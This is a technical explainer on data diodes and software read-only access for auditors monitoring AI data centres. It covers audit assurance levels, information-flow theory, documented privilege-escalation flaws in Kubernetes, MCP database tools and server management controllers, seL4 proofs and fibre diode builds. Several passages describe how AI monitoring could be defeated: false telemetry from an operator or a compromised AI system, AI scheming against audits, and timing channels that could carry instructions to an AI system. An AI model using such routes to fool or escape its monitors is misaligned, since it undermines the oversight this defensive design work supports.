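# One-way hardware links and software read-only access for third-party monitoring of AI systems

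## What a monitoring link has to guarantee

A monitoring link carries data about how an AI system is operating to an outside party that checks on the system. Suppose an auditor has agreed with an AI company to monitor one of its data centres. Two visits a year would miss most of what happens there, so the auditor asks for a continuous feed of data, such as how much computing power each job uses and a fingerprint of the model that is answering customers. The company is willing to share this data but worries about the connection. An ordinary network connection carries traffic both ways, so someone at the auditor's office, or someone who has broken into its computers, could use the feed as a way into the data centre's network.

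Telemetry is the data a system emits about its own working, such as logs, hardware counters or transcripts. The operator is the company or state that runs the AI system, and the monitor is the outside party that reads the telemetry, together with its equipment. A write path is any route by which the monitor can change the state or behaviour of the AI system. Operators have two main ways to close a write path. Software read-only access gives the monitor an account, an interface or a network rule that permits reading and blocks changes. Programs enforce this restriction, and the connection still runs both ways. A one-way link, or data diode, uses hardware that can carry a signal in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a working transmitter only at the AI system's end.

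### Why auditors want a continuous feed

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies, with deep access to non-public information. It grades these audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Length and access | What it cannot detect | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
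|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly queries to the model, plus some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, detailed records of computing use, extensive continuous monitoring | Deception through compromised monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties, compromised hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027 |
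| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques new to the designers, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the upper two levels assume significant investment soon, and the cost estimates are loose, at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. The entry on compromised equipment is the most relevant to a monitoring link. Auditors at AAL-3 assume that the monitoring works as intended. If they have to assume this about the link, the audit cannot exceed AAL-3, however good the rest of it is.

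The case for a continuous feed is that audits go out of date quickly. Companies constantly change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues think a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would match the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Governance and safety culture would get a thorough review once or twice a year, each new training run or release would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as configuration settings. After a material change, the audit certificate would lapse until someone had checked again.

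At the upper levels the auditor also has to rule out cheating, which can be small and quick. The paper's examples are switching off a safety feature and carrying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a data centre on a USB stick. A telemetry feed might well detect that a safety feature had been switched off, but it is harder to see how it would detect the removal of the weights.

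Operators have reason to fear the access this requires. Brundage and colleagues accept that it could expose valuable or security-critical assets to "leaks, theft, or sabotage", and they suggest the data diode as one remedy. A diode at the data centre would continuously emit a small amount of information, which the two sides had negotiated in advance and perhaps formally verified (proved mathematically to meet its specification). Nobody could use the diode to send malicious commands back into the server. The auditor could then be confident that the data centre was still running the audited model and was not training an unaudited one, and the company would put no further secrets at risk. They also suggest a low-tech alternative, the embedded auditor, who works inside the company with at least as much access to information as an ordinary employee. US regulators already embed auditors in this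 way at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear power plants.

This is more a sketch than a design. The passage on diodes is a few lines long, and its only source is an encyclopedia article. It also fails to separate controlling the direction of data flow from limiting what is sent, which need different mechanisms. A diode's hardware makes data flow one way but doesn't control the amount or content, so a fast enough diode could carry the model's weights out as readily as a power reading. Keeping the feed small requires another device or an agreed format, with its own checks. The embedded auditor can ask follow-up questions, which a diode rules out, but a person on the premises has far more ways to affect a system than a cable allows.

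### Three meanings of "no write path"

An operator who demands a link with no write path may mean that no commands can reach the system, that no information can reach it, or that nothing the monitor does can influence it at all. What the operator should install depends on which of these they mean.

Software read-only access is meant to guarantee "no commands". The monitor may request data, but the system refuses any instruction to change something. However, some program on the operator's side has to receive and interpret each request, and if that program has a flaw, a carefully malformed request may do what the permission forbids. The guarantee therefore depends on a good deal of software, all of which counts as a trusted component, meaning a part whose failure or corruption would break the guarantee.

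"No information" is a much stricter requirement. It rules out requests, passwords, acknowledgements that a packet arrived, and patterns in the timing of replies. A one-way link meets this requirement because the monitored system cannot receive any data over it, including commands. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) compares a data diode, which is a one-way link enforced by hardware, with a firewall, which uses rules to decide which traffic may pass between networks. Even if a firewall is set to let data out and nothing in, an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can rewrite the rules. A diode's restriction is physical, so it holds even if attackers control the computers at both ends, which no scheme of accounts and permissions can guarantee. The diode is less convenient for the operator and also for the monitor, who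 can no longer use the link to request a lost packet or ask a question.

The guarantee covers only that link. The monitor's side can bypass the diode if it can reach a management interface on the same rack (a separate port through which staff configure or restart equipment).

No link can guarantee "no influence" by the monitor on the AI system. If the monitor raises a false alarm and the operator halts a long training run to investigate, the monitor has changed the state of the AI system without any signal travelling back up the fibre. An engineer could also copy a file from the monitor's equipment and carry it to the AI system by hand. Hardly anyone would want this guarantee in full, since an audit is meant to change what a company does. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to recommend remedies, and they allow for companies to make repairs before the results come out. An operator can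 sensibly want the monitor's influence to pass through people who are able to refuse it, which depends on procedure and on who may act on an alarm.

### The theory of one-way flow

Computer scientists worked out the logic of this for military systems in the 1970s. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model fits the operator's worry. It ranks programs, users and data by integrity, which is roughly how far one can rely on them being uncorrupted. A program or user may not write to anything ranked higher or read anything ranked lower. If the AI system ranks high and the monitor low, the monitor may read the system's telemetry but may not write to the system, and the system may not read anything that comes from the monitor. Biba treated reading as a way to become corrupted, so the ban on reading covers all information from the monitor, not only commands. Story and den Besten apply this to diodes: less trustworthy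 systems cannot compromise a high-integrity system if it cannot receive information from them.

The Bell-LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973, has the same structure with the directions reversed. It ranks things by secrecy. Nobody may read above their clearance, and no program may write information from its own level to a lower one. The ban on writing down came from a fear of Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while copying secrets to where their author can collect them. The benefit of the ban is that, if no information can leave a system, its secrets stay safe even after an attacker takes the system over.

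An AI system in a monitored data centre ranks high on both secrecy and integrity, so a telemetry feed obeys Biba but breaks Bell-LaPadula. A diode that points outward protects the system from the monitor but doesn't stop the system's secrets from leaking out. A diode that points inward does the opposite. Military networks use inward diodes to bring data from a less secret network to a more secret one, while safety-critical plants, especially nuclear ones, use outward diodes to keep attackers away from the controls. Monitoring an AI system is closer to the power plant case, but unlike the plant, a data centre holds something well worth stealing, so the feed must be small and its contents agreed in advance.

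Both models are lists of forbidden operations. *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, makes the standard criticism of Bell-LaPadula, that it describes mechanisms for preventing illegal flows of information without defining what it means for no such flow to exist. Goguen and Meseguer supplied a definition, which they called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). According to SRI, the research institute where the theory began, one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees.

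The exact version, as Purdue University's *Noninterference* sets it out, starts from a machine that has a state. Users issue commands, commands change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users together, and let P(w) be the same sequence after striking out every command that came from a group G. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees once the machine has run through w from its initial state. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if

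out(w, u) = out(P(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In words, the users in G′ could never tell whether the users in G had been there.

An example with two users shows how strict this is. The operator has one command, *run*, which completes a job, adds one to a counter and writes a line to a log. The monitor also has one command, *read*, which displays the counter. The log has room for four lines, and a job fails if the log is full. If the sequence is *run, read, run, read, run* and *read* leaves the machine exactly as it was, the operator sees three completed jobs at the end, the same as without the monitor's commands. The same holds for every other sequence, so the monitor does not interfere.

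If the machine also records each *read* in the log, as careful administrators would want, the first four commands fill the log and the third job fails. Without the monitor's two commands, all three jobs succeed. The monitor has therefore interfered with the operator's work while staying within the terms of its read-only account. This could not happen over a one-way link, because the operator's machine would send out the counter on its own schedule and the monitor would read a copy elsewhere, so *read* would no longer be a command to the operator's machine. The operator's commands would still interfere with what the monitor reads (without them, it reads zero), and they should, because that interference is the telemetry.

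The same Purdue notes call the definition elegant and natural but doubt how well it fits real systems. They also spell out its assumptions, including that information enters the machine only through commands. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean finds the proper treatment of causes in such models "very tricky" and argues that the programs themselves have to count as inputs. For a monitoring link, this means that a proof covers only the routes included in the model, so it would not cover a maintenance laptop that the model left out.

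Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studied policies in which influence does not pass automatically down a chain. In auditing, such a policy could let the monitor influence a review panel and the panel influence the AI system, while the monitor could influence the system only through the panel. This is probably the closest formal counterpart to the "no influence" guarantee that an operator can reasonably ask for.

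Work moved early from theory to components. *Designing provably correct information networks with digital diodes* (Cohen, 1988) linked the hope of proving a network correct to the use of one-way components. It cites an earlier paper, *Design and administration of distributed and hierarchical information networks under partial orderings*, whose references include the reports by Bell and LaPadula and by Biba.

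### Whom the link has to withstand

A monitoring link's guarantees need to specify an adversary, and the obvious one is a dishonest monitor. It has a right to the feed, knows the format and schedule, and may have supplied some of the equipment or sent staff to help install it. It might want to sabotage the system or learn more than the operator agreed to disclose. Brundage and colleagues think audits at AAL-4 may one day have to verify an understanding between the United States and China, and in that setting each side would assume the other's monitors were dishonest.

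An honest monitor that has been hacked is in some ways worse than a dishonest one, because the contracts, vetting and professional sanctions that restrain a monitor do not restrain an intruder. The intruder inherits the monitor's passwords and keys, so software permissions cannot distinguish between the two. An operator also cannot assume that a competent monitor will keep intruders out. Story and den Besten hold that attacks using zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet, can succeed against nearly any device on the internet, and that AI is speeding up the discovery of these flaws. A monitor that serves several AI companies would be an especially attractive target. The operator's one advantage is that a remote intruder has usually had no part in choosing or installing the link's hardware.

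The remaining adversary is at the sending end of the link. An operator with a training run to hide, or an AI system that has gained control of the machines that write the logs, can send the monitor false data. A one-way link does not prevent this, and if anything leaves the monitor worse off, because the monitor cannot send a challenge and check the response. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that there seemed to be "at least a few months" before AI systems could manage very sophisticated scheming to undermine an audit, and that auditors would eventually have to plan for deception by AI systems as well as by people. A link meant to stay in place for years has to allow for both from the start.

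## Software read-only access: how it is enforced and how it fails

Software read-only access is the usual way to let an outsider look at a computer system. It needs no new hardware, the operator can withdraw it at any time, and the monitor can ask follow-up questions. At best it provides the "no commands" guarantee.

### One read request, step by step

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines. It runs the programs in containers, which isolate them from one another, and an agent on each machine, called the kubelet, starts the containers and reports on them. If an operator runs its AI jobs on Kubernetes, a monitor can read metrics from the kubelet to see how hard the machines are working. According to Kubernetes (2026), the same interface can also run commands inside the containers, so only an access rule prevents a monitor that reads the metrics from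 also controlling the programs.

To make the request, the monitor's computer first sends a packet to open a connection, the node replies, and the monitor's computer confirms. The two machines then set up encryption. The node's network card, operating system and encryption software have all processed data from the monitor's side before the monitor has proved who it is.

The kubelet next authenticates the request, identifying the account by its token, a string that serves as a password. To authorise the request, the kubelet then reduces it to a verb and a resource. A web request of type GET to the metrics address becomes the verb "get" and the resource "node metrics". The kubelet queries the cluster's central server, which checks whether the operator's rules allow the account that combination. If they do, the request goes to a handler, the code that collects the figures and writes the reply.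 All of this runs on top of the operating system, and beneath that are the processor and, on most servers, a separate management controller.

Helton, a security researcher, traced this path through the kubelet's code. His trace shows that the rule applies only to the request's verb and resource, not to what the handler then does. If the verb and resource describe the request incorrectly, the rule can permit something its author meant to forbid.

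For "read-only" to hold, everything in this table has to work:

| Stage | Parts that must work | What a fault could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Network card and driver, the operating system's network code, encryption software | An intruder runs code on the node without any account |
| Authentication | Token check, signing keys, secrecy of the token | An intruder passes as the monitor or as an administrator |
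| Authorisation | Translation into verb and resource, the rules, the server that looks them up | A change passes as a read |
| Answer | The handler and any database or library behind it | A malformed request triggers an action |
| Foundations | Operating system, processor, management controller | An intruder bypasses every check above |
| Administration | Everyone who can edit the rules or install updates | The permission widens later |

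Packets travel inward at every stage, even if the monitor only reads. The operator can reduce the exposure by having its own machines push telemetry out, so they don't have to interpret the monitor's requests. But an ordinary connection still needs acknowledgements, and the operator's network code has to process each one. Software read-only access therefore can't meet the "no information" guarantee.

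### When the rule is wrong

Documented failures fall into four classes. Two are faults in the rules, where a permission allows more than its label suggests or a rule changes after somebody has checked it. In the other two, input escapes from a read-only mode, or the program or controller that answers the request has a flaw.

Many monitoring tools hold a Kubernetes permission, the verb "get" on the resource nodes/proxy, that looks like a right to read. In January 2026, Helton published a finding that it also let the holder run commands. The kubelet had no separate category for running commands, so it checked such requests against the same catch-all resource as many harmless ones. It also chose which verb to check based on how the connection opened. One type of two-way connection always opens with a GET request, so the kubelet checked for "get" and never checked for "create", the verb that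 Kubernetes normally requires for running a command.

An intruder with a monitoring tool's token and a network route to the kubelet could run commands in any container on the nodes within reach. Some of those containers run the cluster's own control software, so the intruder could then take over the whole cluster. The audit log would show the authorisation check but not the command that followed. Helton found the permission that allows this in 69 Helm charts (ready-made installation packages), including charts for several well-known monitoring products. Some use the permission only if the customer turns on an optional feature. Nobody seems to have counted the affected clusters.

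Helton reported the problem on 1 November 2025, and the Kubernetes security team replied twelve weeks later that the behaviour was "working as intended". The team agreed that the permission was risky but thought that a second check on this one path would be brittle and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so that they no longer needed the broad one. Helton objected that Kubernetes had already added such a check elsewhere, and that narrower permissions would not stop anyone who still held the broad one from exploiting the flaw.

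The narrower permissions became a permanent part of Kubernetes with version 1.36 in April 2026, and a monitor can now be given access to metrics alone. (This was probably possible before, because the code that Helton reproduces already had a separate category for metrics, although the Kubernetes project says metrics tools required the broad permission.) The old permission still works, so a tool with the old settings remains dangerous until somebody edits them. The Kubernetes project now describes the old permission as "effectively a node-level superuser capability" and says it may eventually retire its use for monitoring.

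In practice, an operator should ask what an account can make the system do, since the verb in the rule is a poor guide.

The earlier fix that Helton cited involved a rule whose effect changed later. Administrators use a standard Kubernetes tool to run commands in containers. When the developers switched the tool to a newer type of connection by default, the central server began checking whether an account had the "get" permission instead of "create". Accounts with only "get" could then run commands, although nobody had edited their permissions. Helton doesn't say how many clusters were affected. The maintainers called the change an "unexpected side effect", and version 1.35 checks for "create" regardless of connection type.

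That was a developer's mistake, but an administrator can have the same effect by editing one line, on purpose or by accident. The same is true of a mirror port, a setting that makes a network switch copy its traffic to a monitor. Routine upgrades can also change the rules, so they may no longer match what an auditor read. Kubernetes 1.36, for example, automatically adds the new permissions to one built-in administrative role, which is harmless because that role already held the broad permission. The Kubernetes project suggests automated policies that flag or reject the old permission. These would catch honest mistakes, but an intruder with an administrator's account could presumably switch them off.

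### When the program is wrong

Even a correct rule depends on the program that applies it. In November 2024 Anthropic released a reference program that lets an AI model query a PostgreSQL database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An auditor using a model to search stored telemetry might use something similar. The program accepted any query and ran it inside a read-only transaction, a mode in which the database refuses changes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a query could include a command that ended the transaction, and the rest of the query would then run without the restriction.

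An attacker could do whatever the program's database account could do, including deleting every table. Giving that account fewer rights would limit the damage but not prevent all of it. Several users could share one database connection, and the researchers changed its settings so that other people's queries failed. An account with no right to alter data could therefore still disrupt the service.

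Anthropic was slow to fix the flaw. An outside researcher reported it eight days after the release, and Datadog Security Labs found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the program, applied the patch on the day it arrived. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the project as not ready for production use. It left the downloadable package unpatched, and in August people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week. The number of exposed databases is unknown because not every download leads to an installation.

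The same kind of flaw appeared a year later. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a way past the read-only check in Amazon's own MCP program for PostgreSQL, which might let an attacker run operating system commands on the database's host machine. Version 1.1.7 fixed it. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2026) recommends connecting the program through a database account with only the privileges it needs, so that the database enforces the limit whatever query reaches it. This is sound advice for any monitoring account, because the database can refuse any action the account has no right to take, without having to recognise every harmful request as a filter would.

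The flaw may also be below the operating system. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the server even when its operating system is down. AMI makes MegaRAC, one of the most common software packages for these controllers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed that the controller would accept a request without a password if one forged detail made it appear to come from the server itself. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that this new bypass appeared even though AMI had successfully patched a similar one that Eclypsium disclosed in 2023.

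An attacker could gain full administrative control. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists consequences including rewriting the server's firmware, restarting the server endlessly and destroying its hardware with excess voltage. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks and describes them in alarming terms, but the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, confirms that attackers could bypass authentication remotely. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110 devices on the public internet that appeared to run MegaRAC. Censys couldn't tell which versions they ran, so some may have been safe. Its count also leaves out controllers on private networks, the ones a monitoring link would most likely reach.

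AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that HPE and Lenovo had updated their own servers' software and that no attacks using the flaw had yet been seen. By 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are exploiting and had given federal agencies three weeks to act. Eclypsium says this was the first management controller flaw on the list, and notes that AI data centres rely on these controllers to track the temperature and power use of their chips. A monitor might reasonably want those readings. If an operator provided them by giving the monitor an account on the controller, the operator would be relying on a password check that has failed at least twice.

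### The strongest case for software: a proven kernel

Nobody had proved any of the programs in these cases correct. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a machine can access, and it is small enough for mathematicians to reason about in full. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented a computer-checked proof in 2013 that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a policy on where information may flow.

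A monitoring link could use it on a small gateway computer with two partitions, or sealed compartments. Partition 1 would receive telemetry from the AI system. Partition 2 would hold the connection to the monitor and the complicated network software. Partition 2 could read one page of partition 1's memory, and partition 1 could notify partition 2 when new data was ready, but nothing could flow back. Murray and colleagues use this layout as an example. They assume that all the software in both partitions is malicious and working together to break the policy, and that the attacker knows the code of the entire system. An intruder who had completely taken over the monitor's side of the gateway would still have no permitted way to reach partition 1, which makes this arrangement much closer to a diode than to a read-only account.

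The proof has two stages. In the first, which took an earlier project about 25 person-years, researchers proved that the code does only what an abstract specification allows. Write exec(M, s, a) for the set of states that a machine M can reach from state s through a sequence of steps a. The code C is faithful to the specification A if

exec(C, s, a) ⊆ exec(A, s, a) for every s and a.

This means the code never reaches a state that the specification rules out. The second stage proves a version of noninterference for the specification and carries it over to the code. This is difficult because code can meet the specification and still leak information. For example, if the specification lets the kernel hand out any unused identification number, the code could pick an odd or even number according to a secret in another partition and so reveal the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to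 remove every such choice whose outcome a program could see, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

The work exposed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition could detect whether another still held a reference. A more familiar channel arises in ordinary message passing. If the sender has to wait until the receiver is ready, the receiver can signal back by choosing when to be ready, much as a network acknowledgement carries information to the sender. Between partitions, Murray and colleagues allow only notifications that don't make the sender wait, and they proved that the sender sees the same result whatever state the receiver is in.

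The 2013 proof covers a machine with a single processor. It assumes that the compiler, about 450 lines of assembly code, the startup code and the hardware all work correctly, and that whoever sets up the system configures the partitions correctly. For some types of processor, automatic tools now check the compiled program against the proof, so users of those processors need not trust the compiler. Heiser (2026) considers this important because the standard compiler is far larger than the kernel and probably has bugs.

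The most awkward assumption for a monitoring link concerns direct memory access, which lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. A faulty or malicious device could overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* states that such devices must either be absent or have formally verified drivers. Hardware that confines each device to its own area of memory would help, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists it among the features that no verified configuration covers. AI chips and fast network cards depend on direct memory access, so seL4 is an unlikely foundation for the AI servers. seL4 is plausible for a gateway, but someone would first have to verify the drivers for the gateway's network cards or find cards that don't use direct memory access.

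The proof also does not cover timing. Two partitions on one processor share its caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. A program in partition 2 can fill a cache or leave it alone, and a program in partition 1 can detect the difference by timing its own work. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) confirms that seL4's information-flow proofs explicitly do not address such channels.

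The seL4 Foundation notes that the gap affects only the proof that secrets do not leak, and not the separate proof that a program can't change what it has no authority to change. An intruder on the monitor's side therefore can't use timing to alter partition 1's memory, but could use it to pass a message to a program in partition 1 that was already watching for one. This is a minor weakness if the operator is worried about an outside saboteur, but more serious if it fears that its own AI system might be receiving instructions from someone outside.

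The seL4 Foundation has announced the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, which Heiser had expected by mid-2026. This completes the set of security proofs for that family. The proof that the kernel blocks timing channels is further behind. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes the continuing effort, which would require processors that can clear all their internal caches on command and wait for a fixed time before switching partitions. The x86 and Arm processors that his group tested lacked some of the necessary features, though an experimental open-source chip now has them. His colleagues are also developing a form of shared memory that would prevent backward timing signals under what they call a one-way "data diode" policy.

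Sison also identifies a gap above the kernel. Programmers rely on the seL4 manual to know what each kernel function does, but nobody has fully proved that the functions behave as the manual describes. The program that selects the telemetry may also have an ordinary bug, even if the kernel keeps the partitions apart perfectly. The proof is therefore good evidence about which direction data flows through a gateway, but not about whether it is the right data.

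### Flaws found with AI

Permissions have always worked partly because finding a flaw takes skill and time. If AI makes flaws quick and easy to find, a hacked or dishonest monitor becomes more dangerous, even if the software has no more flaws than before.

The specific evidence is still limited. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, built an AI-supported tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers, the same type of program as the two PostgreSQL examples. It found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects, about 1% of the total, and Akamai's description does not make clear how much of the work the AI did. The tool's ability to examine the entire collection is more worrying than the number of vulnerabilities it found. An obscure program that answers a monitor's queries used to be partly protected because few people would bother to study it, and that protection is probably disappearing.

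Defenders can use the same tools. An operator could scan the answering program before connecting a monitor and again after each update, with the advantage of seeing its own code and settings. But the flaws it finds still have to be fixed. The flaw in Anthropic's program was corrected in the source code six months after it was first reported, and attackers were using the MegaRAC flaw within fifteen weeks of AMI's fix. If flaws are found faster but not repaired faster, systems will spend more of their time exposed to flaws that somebody already knows about.

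Easier discovery of vulnerabilities matters most for programs that accept complicated input from the monitor, such as query tools and management controllers. It matters less where the operator pushes out data in a fixed format and the monitor's side returns only acknowledgements, because there is less code to attack. With seL4, attackers would probably concentrate on the drivers and startup code that the proofs don't cover. The risk of an administrator widening a rule by mistake stays the same. For an operator mainly worried about a hacked monitor, AI will probably make it hard to justify a permission on a large, formally unverified system as the only barrier.

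## Building a one-way link: fibre, disconnected transmit lines and taps

A one-way link lacks the hardware that would carry commands from the monitor, so the operator does not have to trust a program to refuse them. Removing that hardware is fairly simple, but getting the remaining equipment to work is harder because most network equipment is built to receive a signal from the other end.

### Which line to remove

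The simplest two-way connection has one line for each direction. One line carries telemetry from the AI system's transmitter to the monitor's receiver. The other runs from the monitor's transmitter to the AI system's receiver, and the operator should remove this one. Removing the telemetry line instead would leave a monitor that could still send commands but receive no telemetry.

The mistake is easy to make because many published designs are for the inward diodes that military networks use. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report from an Australian defence laboratory, describes one. *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Scott, 2015) shows engineers how to build the same kind and points out that the process works equally well in reverse. At one point, Scott himself mistakenly writes "transmit-only" about a network that can only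 receive.

The operator also has to decide whether to break the line by removing the monitor's transmitter, its own receiver, or the cable between them. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) ranks the ways of enforcing direction by strength. It puts equipment with no transmit circuitry at the top, because "software cannot provision hardware that does not exist", and a software policy at the bottom, because the hardware underneath could still transmit. This company preprint is about sending data into an isolated AI terminal whose owner controls the receiving end. With telemetry, the monitor may control the receiving end, and a dishonest monitor could fit a new transmitter. An operator worried about this should make sure its own end has no working receiver.

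### A fibre diode for $70

An ordinary fibre link uses two strands of glass. The transceiver at each end has a laser or light-emitting diode, which sends light down one strand, and a photodetector, which turns light from the other strand into an electrical signal. If the operator removes the strand between the monitor's laser and the AI system's photodetector, the monitor's light has no route to the AI system. The remaining strand connects the AI system's laser to the monitor's photodetector.

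An optical link with only a photodetector at the receiving end is effectively one-way, because a photodetector is a poor transmitter. In Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, an engineer describes such a link as completely one-way "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". Sandia's link began with a serial port and reached 155 Mbit/s after a summer student needed more speed.

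This method requires a link with two strands, but some links send light both ways through a single strand. Google uses such links inside its TPU pods, which are large clusters of its own AI chips, as nacicankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). These links have no spare strand to remove, so the operator would have to build a separate link for telemetry.

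Scott's parts list came to $110, with two media converters (which translate between copper Ethernet and fibre) at $45 each and a $20 two-strand cable. He suggests getting the link to work in both directions first, which makes later faults easier to trace. Unplugging one strand should then make the link one-way, but a converter may not transmit if it detects no incoming signal, because an unplugged strand causes the same loss of signal as a broken one.

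Story and den Besten get around this by feeding the sending converter its own light. They followed instructions from an open-source project, and their diode goes together as follows:

1. A copper cable connects the sending computer to an ordinary gigabit media converter, which has a transmit port and a receive port for fibre.
2. A fibre splitter plugs into the transmit port and divides the light between two outputs.
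3. One output loops back to the same converter's receive port. The converter detects a signal, treats the link as working and transmits. Without this loop, the automatic negotiation that sets up an Ethernet link fails and no data moves.
4. The other output runs to the receive port of a second converter, and another copper cable takes the data on to the receiving computer.
5. The second converter's transmit port has no fibre attached, and electrical tape covers it.

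The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. The $70 doesn't include the computers at either end or the time it takes to set up the software.

The missing fibre probably does more to block the reverse direction than the tape, which Story and den Besten credit with making it physically impossible. The second converter's laser and the first converter's photodetector still work, so anyone with access to the equipment could peel off the tape, unplug the loop and run a fibre between the two ports, restoring an ordinary two-way link in about a minute. The splitter may also let light from the monitor's end leak backwards. The operator should therefore keep both converters and the splitter in a locked enclosure on its own premises.

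In the researchers' laboratory, an ordinary Ethernet cable joined the two computers alongside the diode so that the sender could control the receiver during tests. Both were also on the campus network, so the diode did not isolate either one. This was sensible for an experiment, but a real installation would have to do without those connections.

The converters run at 1 Gbit/s, and the fastest software set-up that completed every test transfer averaged about 620 Mbit/s. This is probably more than enough for telemetry. For comparison, nacicankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia AI chips answering customers exchanges 0.77 Gbit/s with the outside world. The estimate is based on about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, each taking up 250 bytes in the usual format, most of it labelling. A record of how busy the chips are, or a fingerprint of each answer, would need only a small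 part of that traffic.

### What commercial gateways add

Most commercial products add a computer on each side of the diode, and vendors often call the result a unidirectional gateway. The computers are needed because most network programs use TCP, whose opening exchange and acknowledgements cannot cross a diode. Scott explains that they act as proxies, so the one on the sending side replies to the operator's servers itself. The operator's software can then use an ordinary two-way connection to that computer. An acknowledgement from it shows that a record reached the gateway, but not whether the record reached the monitor.

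*Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes one such gateway, which the security company OPSWAT builds from two Linux computers, a blue one that sends and a red one that receives. A program on the blue computer collects data from the operator's servers in one of several industrial formats. Another removes the network addresses and other headers and passes the contents to an optical module, which sends them down a single fibre. The red computer's module receives the light. A program there checks the data and builds new headers, and another delivers the result to the monitor's servers. The operator can add a second fibre that carries the same data in case the first fails.

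Only the optical modules make this arrangement one-way. OPSWAT modifies them so that the blue computer's module can only transmit and the red computer's module can only receive, at 1, 10 or 25 Gbit/s. An intruder who controlled every program on the red computer still could not make its module send light. Fernández Otero describes the gateway as enforcing direction in software as well as hardware, but an operator should not rely on the software, since an intruder could rewrite it. The modified modules are better than the $70 design for an operator who distrusts the monitor, because the protected end has no working receiver. The operator may want to ask the vendor whether it has removed the photodetector or only disconnected it.

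*FT10N-N RS232 to HID (USB) Unidirectional Filter* (2022), a HighSecLabs brochure, describes a much smaller-scale product that copies text from one computer to another. The device contains an optical diode, a separate microcontroller on each side, and a filter that the customer can load with rules about which messages to allow. The separate microcontrollers help keep data flowing one way, because a single chip handling both sides could pass data around the diode. The filter only limits what travels in the permitted direction.

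An opto-isolator is a single small component that contains a light source and a light sensor with no electrical connection between them, so a signal can cross only from source to sensor. The patent *One-way data transfer device with onboard system detection* states that a usable data diode needs more than an opto-isolator, because common Internet protocols depend on replies. The extra parts of a gateway therefore mostly add convenience, and a buyer willing to use simpler software can do without them.

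Commercial gateways also add risk. Scott warns that most contain Linux computers, which are a potential weakness if nobody keeps them up to date. OPSWAT's product has a web page and a command line for changing its settings, and the operator has to block the monitor's access to both on the blue computer. According to Scott, vendors often have to maintain these gateways themselves. If a vendor does this remotely, its connection becomes another way into the operator's side.

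Scott considers it a strength of industrial gateways that hackers have trouble getting one to study. That offers little protection here, because the monitor may have half of a gateway in its own office.

Prices vary widely. Scott put industrial gateways at $100,000 or more in 2015. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US Defense Department research programmes, looked at a newer class of industrial diode for tasks such as tracking the condition of equipment, and found that a continuous stream of data could cost less than one business trip. The benefits of the expensive products are hard to judge. Story and den Besten note that vendors publish no data on how reliably their products transfer data, and that one vendor's diode doesn't work with another's. A buyer may be paying mainly for support, ready-made connections to industrial equipment and official certificates.

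### Disconnected copper and serial lines

Copper Ethernet cable works as a one-way link only at low speeds. At 10 and 100 Mbit/s, Ethernet normally uses two of the four twisted pairs in a standard cable, one for each direction. A builder can cut the pair that carries signals from the monitor and leave the other intact. As with fibre, the sending port may then report a broken link, in which case the builder has to supply a substitute signal or force the port to transmit.

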